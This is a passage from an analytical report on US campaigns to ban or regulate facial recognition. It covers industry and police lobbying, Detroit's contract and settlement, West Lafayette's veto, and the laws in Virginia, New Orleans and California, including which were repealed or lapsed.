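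After the vote, SIA asked Mayor Brandon Scott to reject the ban and appoint a commission of privacy advocates, police and companies to recommend guidelines within 180 days. It also supported a separate council proposal for a task force. The ban still took effect that September.

Baltimore's law was narrower than the industry's warnings suggested. It did not cover the police department, which was then legally a state agency outside the council's control. Campus Safety's *Campuses, Law Enforcement Reckon with Facial Recognition Bans* (2021) notes that the law also exempted systems that control entry to buildings. So Baltimore banned shops from using a technology that its police could keep using, nearly the opposite of what San Francisco did.

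The ban was also set to end on 31 December 2022 unless the council extended it. The council let it expire, and businesses could again use facial recognition under city law, about sixteen months after the ban began.

Kirsch, the bankers and the Business Alliance had all asked Portland for a moratorium instead of a permanent ban. Kirsch seems to have wanted time to do the work properly, but the change could matter more than it sounds. Baltimore's companies lost the vote by a wide margin and still got the technology back without having to win another one. In Portland, they would have needed a majority to repeal the ban.

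### Microsoft and Washington's rules

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had been calling for legislation to regulate facial recognition since 2018. In March 2020 Washington, the company's home state, passed SB 6280, which requires human review and, for ongoing surveillance, a warrant. The bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a Democratic state senator who also worked at Microsoft as a programme manager. Smith welcomed the law when the governor signed it. The state's ACLU affiliate had opposed the bill and wanted a moratorium.

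Nguyen had a plain conflict of interest, since his employer, Microsoft, sold the kind of product he was regulating. His job is weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled the bill's text. The company openly supported rules for facial recognition, and legislators who wanted safeguards could vote for the bill regardless of who employed its sponsor.

Under a law like Washington's, vendors can still sell facial recognition to the police, whereas a ban shuts them out however good their product is. Washington's law lets an agency use the technology if it meets certain requirements. Insurance Journal reports that one of these is to test the software beforehand "in operational conditions". This is more demanding than a laboratory test because police pictures are often poor. A large company with accurate software could expect to pass more easily than a small competitor.

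The law also gave opponents of bans an example to point to. Four months after it passed, Kirsch recommended it to Portland as a starting point for the city's own standards. The Business Alliance and the Technology Association praised other states that had "successfully worked with stakeholders" on legislation. Campaigners for bans could no longer say the only choice was between a ban and no rules.

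But Portland did not follow the example of Washington's statewide rules, and evidently not everyone in Washington was satisfied with them either. In 2021 King County, which includes Amazon's headquarters in Seattle and Microsoft's in Redmond, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

### The pauses of June 2020

During the protests over George Floyd's murder, three large companies announced limits on their sales of facial recognition within four days. IBM's limit was the broadest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, to police or anyone else. On 10 June Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for one year. The next day Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human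 rights".

Amazon explained its pause by saying that it had long asked governments for stronger rules and that "Congress appears ready to take on this challenge". Congress had not passed such rules by May 2021, when Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft's condition is also still unmet, and members of Congress were still reintroducing their moratorium bill in September 2026.

The announcements affected some police forces. The sheriff's office in Washington County, next to Portland, lost Rekognition that month, after using it since 2016. But Amazon's pause covered only the police, and Portland was about to restrict shops' use of facial recognition. Amazon was still registered to lobby the city that summer.

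It isn't clear whether the pauses helped campaigners. Companies with good reason to defend the product were in effect admitting that something was wrong with how police might use it. But Kirsch cited the pauses to argue for a moratorium, saying a temporary limit would match what the companies themselves were doing. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and a councillor who believes the problem is already being dealt with has less reason to pass a law.

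The pauses left police business to companies that were less famous and more dependent on it. In 2022 SIA's members included Clearview AI, Idemia and Motorola Solutions. Insurance Journal pointed out that a change in public mood could bring them a larger share of the $124 billion a year that state and local governments spend on policing. Clearview had just settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main system to private American companies, so it needed police customers even more. It also had much less of a public reputation to protect than Amazon, which could give up a few sheriffs' offices with almost no loss of revenue.

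So the pauses probably did little to weaken the opposition and may have strengthened it. This is partly a guess, because nobody has published sales figures showing who gained the customers that Amazon and the others gave up.

### How the Security Industry Association worked

Specialist vendors could leave much of the lobbying of local councils to the Security Industry Association (SIA). By late 2021, SIA ran a working group of more than 30 companies that advised on facial recognition bills and took part in lobbying and publicity. Jake Parker, its senior director of government relations, told Campus Safety that bans had done best at the local level, where the ACLU and other groups led the campaigns, and that most states that considered a ban had rejected it.

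The industry had a standard reply to the campaigners' model ordinance, which any council member could copy. SIA gave Portland in 2020 and Baltimore in 2021 much the same advice. It agreed that governments should prevent misuse, listed uses that a ban would end, and asked officials to work with industry on something narrower. Its chief executive, Don Erickson, signed the Portland letter and made the statement on Baltimore.

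SIA changed the benefits it cited as circumstances changed. In July 2020 it told Portland that hospitals could use facial recognition to check in patients without contact during the pandemic and to identify people who arrived unconscious. It also warned that small businesses, already struggling, would face "frivolous lawsuits" like those brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law. With both points, SIA was defending private use and did not address the case against police searches.

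In August 2020 SIA published its own principles for how police, other public agencies and companies should use the technology. It could then tell a council that the industry had already drawn up rules. Airline, travel, security and biometrics groups also joined other businesses in asking President Biden to reject bans and to support more research, testing and government accountability.

Parker also tried to discourage people from calling every use of facial recognition "surveillance." "Surveillance is a scary word for a lot of people," he said, and he thought using it so broadly encouraged bans. His objection was reasonable for a phone that unlocks for its owner, but weaker for software that police can also run on footage of a crowd.

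He was less convincing when he called it a misconception that police worked without rules. He said most large jurisdictions that used facial recognition had rules of procedure, even if no legislature had passed a law. But police in New Orleans and Milwaukee had no such rules for the searches they requested.

SIA's clearest local success may have been the exemptions in Minneapolis and Baltimore for systems that control access to buildings, which many of its members sell. It is hard to say whether SIA won these exemptions or the councils thought of them unaided, but they removed a reason for security companies to object without giving the police anything. SIA's larger aim was to replace bans with rules. Lashrecse Aird, who wrote Virginia's moratorium, believed that companies wanted to use the state's 2022 law as a model to defeat bans across the country.

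### What police asked for

Unlike companies, police chiefs could bargain with a council by explaining how a proposed ban would affect work the city was paying for and offering to accept part of the ban. Police in San Francisco and Boston got some of what they wanted this way, but Oakland's council refused its chief's offer.

The most practical complaint was that some bans defined facial recognition too broadly. Christian Quinn, a retired police major from Fairfax County, Virginia, described an examiner searching thousands of pictures on a phone seized in a child exploitation case. Software that groups similar images can show how many victims there are and whether any might still be found. Quinn told Campus Safety that a ban on all "digital facial comparisons" would prevent this use, sometimes because its drafters hadn't thought of it. He said he wanted regulation, not "a Wild West environment".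 A council could meet his objection with a narrow exception and still ban searches for suspects, so his example supports careful drafting more than it supports leaving the technology unrestricted.

Police also had influence that had little to do with facial recognition. In West Lafayette, Indiana, the council failed twice in six months to pass a ban. The mayor, John Dennis, a former police officer, said that banning the technology would be "a little short-sighted". David Sanders, the councillor who proposed the bans, thought his colleagues were mainly worried about worsening officers' already low morale. Vendors couldn't have made that argument, and better evidence about error rates wouldn't have answered it.

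In New York, the POST Act took three years to pass because the city's large police department and the mayor opposed it. The act requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance equipment, but it doesn't ban anything or even let the council refuse a purchase. The council approved it in June 2020 with enough votes to override a veto. Since even a disclosure law met this much opposition, it isn't surprising that a ban made no progress.

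Police unions and sheriffs' associations are harder to find in the local fights. GeekWire's list of opponents of Portland's ban names business groups, vendors' associations and a think tank, but no police organisation. Minnesota's police association declined to comment on the Minneapolis ban. Milwaukee's police union objected after the chief had given up the technology. Sheriffs had little reason to fight city ordinances that did not bind them, and Virginia's sheriffs' association became active only when a state bill covered sheriffs.

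### Who had more influence?

In cities, police had more influence than companies, and ignoring the police chief was a bigger risk for a council than ignoring Amazon. Portland is the best test of what companies could do by themselves, since its proposal threatened private sales and drew opposition from Amazon, banks and two national trade groups. They lost on nearly every point. Baltimore's council also rejected the industry's case by a large majority, though the ban's time limit later gave companies what they wanted. Police departments won amendments even in cities that passed bans, and New York and West Lafayette passed no ban, but police did not get their way in Minneapolis or Springfield.

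Companies had a better chance of influencing state legislatures than city councils. A trade association can follow one state bill more easily than dozens of councils, and legislators who have to write rules for every police force in the state need technical advice. Washington's law suited Microsoft, but it also included conditions that a police lobbyist probably would not have proposed, such as the warrant requirement.

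Police still had influence at the state level. When the ACLU tried to make California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras permanent, it said the resistance came from law enforcement. The influence of police and vendors is hard to separate because they usually wanted compatible things. Police could explain to legislators why they needed facial recognition, and vendors could supply the accuracy standards and model rules that made it easier to vote to allow it.

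## Why did campaigns fail in some cities and in most state legislatures?

Detroit's council voted in September 2020 to keep paying for facial recognition software, even though campaigners there had stronger evidence of local harm than campaigners in any city that had passed a ban. By that summer, national media had reported that the city's police had arrested two Black men, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, after false matches. The ACLU called Detroit the first American city where facial recognition had led to false arrests.

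### Detroit renews its contract

Detroit launched Project Green Light in 2016. Participating businesses install cameras, and police monitor video from hundreds of these locations. In July 2017 the city bought a facial recognition system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, for just over $1 million. America Under Watch, a study from Georgetown Law, found that the contract included software for scanning at least 100 live video feeds at once, and that the feeds were to come from the Green Light cameras.

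The contract expired in July 2020. City officials had proposed a two-year, $220,000 extension in June but held it back for three months. *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* (Ikonomova, 2020) reports that public anger over the two arrests died down in that time. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers extend police face biometrics contract in Detroit* more charitably attributes the delay to the council's wish to study the objections.

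On the morning of 29 September, a caravan of protesters drove to the house of a Detroit council member, and about 30 people spoke against facial recognition when the council met that day. Tawana Petty of the Detroit Community Technology Project told the council that the technology was "racially biased and being banned in predominantly white cities". Detroit is about 80 per cent Black. According to BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* (2020), she said history would record that a mostly Black council had crushed a Black city in step with a racist president.

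Detroit's city council approved the police facial recognition contract 6–3. Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020) reports that James Tate, who voted for it, said many crime victims did not feel safe and wanted the police to have every possible tool. The council president, Brenda Jones, also wanted to help those victims but voted no because the equipment had hurt the people it misidentified.

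Police had used the software 106 times that year and credited it with helping in 12 arrests. Chief James Craig conceded that 96 per cent of the potential matches were wrong. That figure may overstate the problem, since each search produced a list of candidates and at most one could be the right person. Craig defended the software by saying that his staff checked the results. But in the Williams and Oliver cases, detectives had ignored the department's own guidelines. One of these reserved the software for violent crimes, and detectives had accused Williams of shoplifting.

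A no vote on Detroit's maintenance contract would not by itself have stopped the facial recognition searches. Officials told the council beforehand that the city owned the software and that its own technology department could take over some of the support. Police had already kept using the system after the earlier contract ended in July. In San Francisco and Minneapolis, campaigners had put an ordinance before the council, which the police had to obey once it passed. Detroit's campaigners were opposing only a contract, so even if they had won, the mayor and the police chief, who both supported the software, could have kept it.

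### An oversight law with gaps, then a settlement

In May 2021 Detroit's city council unanimously passed an oversight ordinance, Community Input Over Government Surveillance. Under the City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021), a department that wants to buy surveillance technology must submit a report describing it, and the council must hold a public hearing. The ACLU of Michigan enthusiastically supported the ordinance.

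Petty had worked on an early draft of the ordinance but withdrew her support, saying that the police had obtained too many exceptions. One exempts their use of new technology in "exigent circumstances", which the ordinance does not define. She said in BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough* that she was "beyond exhausted" by the fight.

She was right about the gaps in the ordinance, which exempts technology the city was already using, including the facial recognition system bought in 2017. When residents sued over contracts for gunshot sensors, the city's lawyers won by pointing out that police had the sensors before the ordinance passed. BridgeDetroit (2023) could not find any of the required annual reports online, and an ACLU lawyer said the law gave residents no way to enforce it in court.

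Williams got further by suing. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*), which was more than the contract extension had cost. The city also accepted binding rules for its police in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

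- Police may search only with a still image, and only when investigating a violent crime or a serious home break-in. They may not run the software on live or recorded video.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a match before a detective receives it.
- The detective then needs independent evidence before showing the suspect's photograph to a witness. This matters because the software picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness may easily choose the wrong one.
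- Police may not arrest someone on the strength of a match and a witness's choice alone. They need further evidence.
- The department had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match came before an arrest or a warrant.

Either side can ask the court to enforce these terms, an option the ordinance lacked. The court's power to enforce them and the city's promise not to weaken the rules both end in June 2028. The police commissioners could then loosen the rules if the department asked.

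Mary Sheffield, who voted against the contract in 2020 and wrote the oversight ordinance, was mayor by September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Detroit Mayor Mary Sheffield speaks on controversies*). Detroit's police still run facial recognition searches, though far fewer than in 2023.

### Did anyone answer Petty?

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, use Detroit as one of three cases to ask why officials so often consult the public about an automated system and then deploy it unchanged. They blame what they call the legibility trap, in which officials record public input in forms they can file and count, such as the number of meetings held or of comments for and against. A demand that the city not use a system at all doesn't fit those forms, so officials record it as one more preference and it loses its force.

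Two researchers collected 22 documents on Detroit's cameras, a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. Each coded every document for five things, including whether residents appear in their own words, how officials describe their input, and what residents said elsewhere that the official text leaves out. They argue that Petty was describing how Detroit, a majority-Black city, was treating its residents, and that Tate's reply about crime victims turned this into a disagreement over safety tools. They think Oakland partly avoided this problem because its ordinance required the council to consider an outside commission's advice and find that the benefits outweighed the costs before approving anything.

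The evidence for the Detroit part of this is thin. Pandey and Saxena's source for the hearing is a radio station's news story, not a transcript, so they can't know what else council members said. According to Michigan Public's account of the same vote, Raquel Castañeda-Lopez objected to the use of a biased technology in a mostly Black city and called that "the crux of the issue", so at least one member took up Petty's argument directly. Pandey and Saxena also write that Detroit signed the 2017 contract without council approval, but Ikonomova reports that the council approved it.

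Their method has limits, which they acknowledge. Deciding what an official text has left out takes judgement, and they don't report how often the two coders agreed. All three cases are American places with organised opposition. Reading documents also can't establish why six council members voted yes.

It is easier to accept the practical conclusion that testimony counts for more when a body outside the agency already has the power to refuse. Detroit's council lacked that power in 2020, since officials planned to continue the searches whatever it decided.

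### West Lafayette's majority was too small

The city council of West Lafayette, Indiana, home of Purdue University, passed a ban 5–4 on 1 November 2021. Shannon Kang, the president of Purdue's student body, voted for it and said the ordinance would send a message even if it never took effect.

The West Lafayette City Council approved a ban on government use of facial recognition in 2021, but the mayor, John Dennis, vetoed it and it never took effect. The police chief, Troy Harris, had told the council that a ban could set his department back a decade, and Dennis had repeated that he would veto it. In WBAA's *West Lafayette City Council approves ban on facial recognition technology* (2021), Dennis said officers needed to know that they were "supported and loved by their community". In his formal veto message, attached to the City of West Lafayette's *An Ordinance Banning Government Use of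 Facial-Recognition Surveillance Technology* (2021), he instead wrote that police used the software "effectively, accurately, and fairly, every day in our City", and that the council had no authority to ban a police method without his consent.

The claim about daily use is hard to reconcile with what his police said. A lieutenant told WVPE (*In West Lafayette, a ban on facial recognition technology failed*, 2022) that the department "rarely" used facial recognition because it seldom had a decent photograph of a suspect. When it did, it sent the picture to a state agency.

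David Sanders, the ban's sponsor, needed six of the nine votes to override the veto. He started with five but had only three by the December vote, according to WBAA's *City council shoots down effort to override veto* (2021). At least two members who had supported the ban would not vote to override the mayor. Councillor Kathy Parker imagined a resident bringing police a picture of an attacker and being told that an ordinance stopped them from looking for him.

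Sanders tried to meet that objection. His second ordinance let police use facial recognition for violent crimes if an officer filed a sworn statement with the city court. He also had new evidence that the Indiana State Police had used Clearview 3,067 times in 2020 and 2021, about eight times as often as they used the only product named in their published policy. Harris said he had never heard of Clearview.

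The weaker ordinance did worse: on 2 May 2022, two members voted for it, six voted against and one abstained. Sanders's explanation was that his colleagues feared hurting officers' morale. That fits the result better than the idea that they were worried mainly about unsolved violent crimes, because in that case the exception should have gained votes.

The same evening, the council voted 7–2 to limit the city's licence plate cameras, as WBAA's *West Lafayette City Council passes a resolution* (2022) reports. Police may keep the images for no more than 30 days and may share them only with other police forces helping in an investigation. The council was willing to protect privacy when the police chief agreed, and Harris, who had opposed any restriction on facial recognition, supported these limits.

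Springfield's mayor had also threatened a veto, and the city's police had no facial recognition. But the council gave the proposal preliminary approval by 9–3, according to WAMC's *Springfield City Council postpones final vote face technology ban*, so the mayor had a reason to bargain, whereas Dennis faced a majority of one.

### New York turns to businesses

Campaigners in New York City have not won a ban on police use, but they have twice won laws requiring disclosure. The POST Act of 2020 made the police publish their surveillance policies. In February 2022, Eric Adams, the new mayor, said police could use facial recognition safely under existing rules. The council strengthened the act in April 2025. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025), police must now track the data they share with other governments and name every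 outside body that receives it. Crystal Hudson, who sponsored one of the bills, said facial recognition had led to the wrongful arrest of many New Yorkers, but her remedy was more transparency, and the police kept the technology.

Campaigners have come closer to a ban on private use. The council was already debating bills to ban facial recognition by businesses and landlords in 2024, and Biometric Update's *Bills to ban facial recognition spark lively debate in New York council* notes that members had revived them from earlier sessions. The council considered the bills again at a hearing in March 2026. At a rally beforehand, speakers also called for a full ban on police and government use, according to *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026), from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.). The New York group lists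 a government ban among its *Priority Bills*.

*Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that by August a majority of the council and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supported the business bill. Its supporters had cast James Dolan, the owner of Madison Square Garden, as the villain because he had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing him. The opposition now came from business. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association told Facilities Dive that companies could face lawsuits over door-entry systems even if they followed the city's existing privacy rules.

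The first wave of bans restricted governments and mostly left businesses alone. New York may end up doing the reverse, restricting businesses and mostly leaving government alone. That would suit the city's politics, because its police have used facial recognition since 2011 and a council member can vote against Dolan's cameras without having to justify taking a tool away from detectives.

### Madison and Pittsburgh pass partial laws

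Madison's 2020 ordinance, which passed 17–2, also lets police keep using facial recognition to find missing children and victims of human trafficking and child sexual exploitation. The department's Special Victims Unit was already working with outside companies on such cases, and the acting chief, Vic Wahl, said this had helped it remove 12 young people from trafficking that year.

Wahl also hoped to use the technology for other serious crimes in future. Zachary Henak, a council member, proposed letting police use it to identify the dead, look for missing adults and search for suspects in serious felonies, but his proposal lost 5–14, the Daily Cardinal reports. The council let police continue their existing use of the technology but did not let them expand it. Madison's law is therefore stronger than its carve-out suggests, because it stopped ordinary searches for suspects before detectives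 came to depend on them.

Pittsburgh's ordinance did much less, because it leaves police free to use searches run by other agencies. Motherboard reports that one council member called the rule "irrelevant", and Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics rules passed for Pittsburgh police use* also predicts that it will have little practical effect. Supporters could say they had passed a law on facial recognition, and the police had no reason to oppose it.

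### What happened to the state bills

The usual count of state failures is 17, and it comes from the Security Industry Association, which was lobbying against bans at the time. The association's list, published in SDM's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021), covers states where legislatures rejected or failed to advance bills in 2020 and 2021. It includes states with Democratic legislatures, such as California and Hawaii, and states with Republican ones, such as Kentucky and South Carolina.

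The association counted a state if any bill to ban or heavily restrict facial recognition failed there, even if another one passed. Maine, Massachusetts and Washington are on the list although all three enacted limits in those years. So is California, which already had a moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras. The association also counted bills that never came to a vote the same way as bills that legislators debated and defeated. Most state bills on any subject fail, and legislators reintroduce some of them. Lashrecse Aird's first bill in Virginia failed in 2020, a year before she won a moratorium.

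Still, the association was right that bans did badly in the states, and its examples help to explain why. Nearly all the bills covered every state and local agency, not just the police. A Colorado House committee rejected one 12–0 in May 2021, after the state's labour department testified against it as well as sheriffs and police chiefs. Witnesses said agencies needed to verify people's identities to detect fraud in state programmes. Montana's justice department raised concerns about prison security, and the House voted that state's bill down. A New Hampshire Senate committee unanimously rejected a bill partly because it might hinder investigations of child sex offenders and human traffickers. Honolulu's city government worried that Hawaii's bill would cut its police off from federal and other states' databases.

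A city council considering a ban usually heard from one police department, which might not use the technology, while state legislators also heard from prisons and benefit offices.

Vermont avoided most of this by restricting only law enforcement. In October 2020 it became the first state to forbid police from using facial recognition without the legislature's express permission, which makes its law a directive moratorium. Legislators added the exception for child sex crimes in May 2021.

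Maine's legislature began with a broad ban on government use and in June 2021 passed an amended version that still covers public agencies generally but makes a narrow exception for police. Police cannot run their own system, but they can ask the state's vehicle licensing bureau or the FBI to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed a serious crime.

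Massachusetts has more local bans than any other state, but its state law is weaker than Maine's. Legislators put a near-ban into a police reform bill at the end of 2020, then replaced it with rules after Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign the bill in that form. As in Maine, police have to send their requests to another agency. They usually need a court order too, but to get one they only have to show that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation, a much easier test than Maine's.

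Other states have mostly written rules too. Both Utah's Department of Public Safety and the ACLU supported the state's March 2021 law. Virginia replaced its moratorium with rules in 2022. Montana in 2023 and Maryland in 2024, both on the association's list of failures, passed laws that let police keep using facial recognition, mainly for serious crimes. In May 2025, a New York State Senate committee advanced a bill to ban police use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *New York senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance*.

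### Testing the explanations

These campaigns lost at different points, and no single cause fits all of them.

| Place | Police use at the time | Where the campaign lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Owned a system since 2017 | Council vote, 6–3 |
| West Lafayette | Rare, through state agencies | Mayor's veto of a 5–4 vote |
| New York City | Routine since 2011 | No ban on police use passed |
| Colorado | Police and other state agencies objected | House committee, 12–0 |
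| Massachusetts | Continued under the final rules | Governor's objection |

Existing police use explains well why campaigns failed in Detroit and New York, and it explains what Madison exempted from its ban. It doesn't explain why the campaign failed in West Lafayette, where officers rarely used the technology, or why bans passed in Minneapolis and New Orleans, where police did use it. One difference is that police in Minneapolis and New Orleans relied on other agencies to run their searches, while Detroit had bought its own system. BridgeDetroit reports that 80 employees at the city's surveillance centre had training in the software. Giving up the system would have wasted what the city had already spent on it and on training.

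Detroit's police also used facial recognition openly. The council had approved the purchase in 2017, and the police had turned their guidelines into a formal policy in September 2019. Council members couldn't say they had been deceived, as members in New Orleans could three months later. Two wrongful arrests did not have the same effect. This one comparison suggests that councils may forgive harmful mistakes more readily than deception. Supporters of the software could call the arrests failures to follow the rules, promise to follow them in future, and point to murder victims in a city with very high rates of violent crime.

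Organised police lobbying matters more in state legislatures than in cities. Munira Mohamed of Minnesota's ACLU affiliate told Motherboard that the police lobby is especially powerful in legislatures, which pushes campaigners towards cities and leaves gaps between police forces. Colorado's hearing supports her claim. Virginia supports it indirectly, since its moratorium passed when the sheriffs' association had misread the bill. In West Lafayette, however, a police chief and a mayor who used to be an officer were enough to defeat the campaign without any lobby.

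A state bill has to get through committees, usually two chambers and a governor, and any of them can stop it. This happened in Massachusetts, and on a smaller scale in West Lafayette, where most of the council wanted the ban. But the bills in Colorado, New Hampshire and Montana lost badly or early, and would probably have failed even if they had faced only a single vote.

Matt Cagle's view, that councils respond better to local groups than state legislatures do because councils answer to fewer people, is the hardest to test because nobody has compared how much campaigning went on in each of the 17 states. Vermont and Maine have small populations, and a few determined residents can reach a legislator there more easily than in California. But New Hampshire and Montana also have small populations, and legislators in both rejected their bills. In Detroit, residents reached their council without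 difficulty, but six of its nine members voted against them.

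## Which bans lasted, and did they stop police use?

Most of the city bans have lasted. Local governments passed roughly 23 by the end of 2021, and New Orleans is the only one known to have repealed its ban so that police could use facial recognition again. Baltimore let its ban on private use expire. State restrictions have been less durable. Virginia replaced its moratorium after a year, and California let its rule on body cameras expire. Police in some cities with surviving bans still got search results, usually by asking a neighbouring force.

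### Virginia writes rules instead

Virginia's 2021 moratorium had no end date, so supporters of police use had to win a vote to lift it. They did so in 2022 with SB 741, sponsored by Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator, and Jay Leftwich, a Republican delegate. The bill became law in April and took effect in July.

The new law passed with votes from both parties. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats supported it in the House, and 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate. Those totals, 54 of 100 delegates and 27 of 40 senators, were well short of the support for the moratorium, which had passed both chambers without a vote against it. Every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus voted for the new law, even though its opponents still warned of racial bias.

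The stricter text passed in two days in 2021, before vendors could do much about it. After that defeat, company lobbyists "came prepared" in 2022, in Insurance Journal's paraphrase of Surovell, with legislation that a lawmaker worried about false matches could support.

They could also point to recent murders. According to the Security Industry Association, two cases in Northern Virginia "loomed large" in the debate: the killings by a serial killer whom newspapers called the shopping cart killer, and the murder of a man at a cash machine in Falls Church. The association argued only that facial recognition "could have provided an advantage" in such investigations and offered no evidence that a search would have identified either killer.

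Christian Quinn, the retired police major from Fairfax County, told a committee that analysts had used facial recognition software in thousands of cases without a misidentification, though he couldn't have known about mistakes that nobody discovered. He also described a case in the technology's favour, in which his analysts told detectives that a man already in jail was not the person in their picture.

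SB 741 lists 14 purposes for which police may run facial recognition searches. It bars them from tracking a known person's movements through public places in real time and from citing a match in a warrant application. Misuse can be a misdemeanour. Each department must notify its local government, publish a policy and report annually how many searches it ran. The law loosened restrictions on local police but imposed new ones on the State Police, whom the moratorium had exempted. Leftwich used this to win over doubters, asking them, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?"

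The accuracy rule is weaker than it sounds, because a product has to reach 98 per cent in only one NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. The pictures in that test may be much clearer than a still from a shop camera. The Security Industry Association acknowledged that NIST had not designed its programme to certify products against a standard, but pointed out that some of the tests use poorer pictures.

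Lashrecse Aird, who wrote the moratorium, had left the legislature by then. She suspected that companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere, and she has proved half right. The association promoted Virginia's law as part of an "emerging trend", and Montana and Maryland later passed their own rules permitting facial recognition, but neither state had a ban to defeat. The association also said San Francisco was reportedly reconsidering its ban, but the city kept it.

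### New Orleans lifts its ban

Eugene Green, a New Orleans council member, proposed in February 2022 to allow all four technologies that the city had banned in 2020. He withdrew the measure from committee in June and proposed a narrower one in July. It let police request facial recognition searches for a list of violent crimes and use devices that imitate cell towers, but kept the bans on predictive policing and on software that tracks people by features such as their clothing.

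Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and the NOLA Coalition had been asking for the change for months. The coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred businesses and community groups, said it had formed to reduce violent crime. Opponents included EPIC (2022), which joined other groups in a letter arguing that such surveillance technologies had no demonstrated effect on crime.

The council passed Green's ordinance 4–2 on 21 July. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that Freddie King, Oliver Thomas and Joe Giarrusso voted with Green, while JP Morrell and Lesli Harris voted against. Helena Moreno, who had co-written the original ban, was at home with COVID-19 symptoms. Without her, amendments that would have required a judge's review and regular reports failed.

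Crime was rising. By the day of the vote, the city had recorded 148 homicides, up from 113 by the same date in 2021, according to Fox News' *Amid 'desperate crime' crisis, New Orleans police don't feel supported*. That is an increase of 31 per cent. When the council passed the ban, murders had recently fallen to their lowest level in decades.

The police could not show that facial recognition would help. Harris asked Sergeant David Barnes how often officers had used it before the ban and with what results, but Barnes had no figures. City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022) nevertheless quotes the mayor calling it a "force multiplying tool". Jason Williams, who had written the first draft of the ban as a council member and was by then the district attorney, had used almost the same phrase to the council.

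Two weeks later the ban's defenders recovered part of what they had lost. Moreno, Morrell and Harris proposed a "guardrails" ordinance that would have required officers to get approval from a judge or magistrate before each request. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The council removed the requirement and passed the rest 6–0, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition*. A member of the public asked why the council had approved the technology at all if the judges did not understand it.

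The version that passed barred police from using facial recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. It also required them to report their requests to the council, with details of the suspect and any arrest. Nobody had been able to answer Harris's question in July, but within a year the city had some figures.

### California lets its moratorium lapse

California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired on 1 January 2023 without a repeal vote, because state senators had added a sunset clause when they passed it in 2019. Senator Steven Bradford had tried to make the ban permanent by introducing SB 1038 in February 2022.

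The bill cleared its committee 4–1. On 26 May the full Senate voted 19–9 for it, but a bill needs 21 votes from the 40 senators, however many of them vote, so it failed. Twelve senators recorded no vote, which had the same effect as voting no. FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022) records that the Senate agreed 38–0 to let Bradford try again, but the bill went to the inactive file the next day. The moratorium ended because the bill did not pass.

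Senate committee staff looked for evidence that the moratorium had significantly hampered police in its first two years and neither found nor received any, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). Opponents of the 2019 law had nine votes and would have needed 21 to repeal it if it had been permanent.

Campaigners tried again in 2023 with AB 1034, which would have restored the moratorium for ten years and covered requests to other agencies as well as a department's own searches. More than 50 civil rights groups supported the bill and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the technology was still too unreliable, especially on footage from a moving officer's wide-angle camera, but it cut the moratorium to three years so that legislators could reconsider as the technology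 improved. The bill did not become law.

By then, Phil Ting, the Assembly member who wrote the 2019 moratorium, was sponsoring a competing bill, AB 642. It would have required written policies and forbidden police to arrest someone based on a match alone, but it would have allowed searches with images from any source, including live images from body cameras. AB 642 also failed, and a similar bill, AB 1814, died in the Senate's appropriations committee in August 2024.

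Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024), in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, celebrated that last defeat. They argued that police can easily satisfy a rule requiring some evidence besides the match by showing a witness the matched person's photograph in a line-up. They also wrote that nearly all the known wrongful arrests had happened in places that already had such a rule.

Their objection to the bill is persuasive, but the outcome satisfies neither side. California has enough opposition to block a law permitting facial recognition but not enough support to pass a ban, so it has had neither since 2023. Police there may use the technology unless their own city forbids it. The lack of a ban may have had little practical effect at first, because Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, had declined to put facial recognition in them.

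### Why these three and not the others?

| Law | In force | How it ended | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia moratorium | July 2021 to June 2022 | Legislature replaced it with rules | 54 delegates and 27 senators in favour |
| New Orleans ban | December 2020 to July 2022 | Council allowed searches again | 4–2 |
| California body-camera moratorium | January 2020 to January 2023 | Reached its end date | 19–9 to extend, two short |

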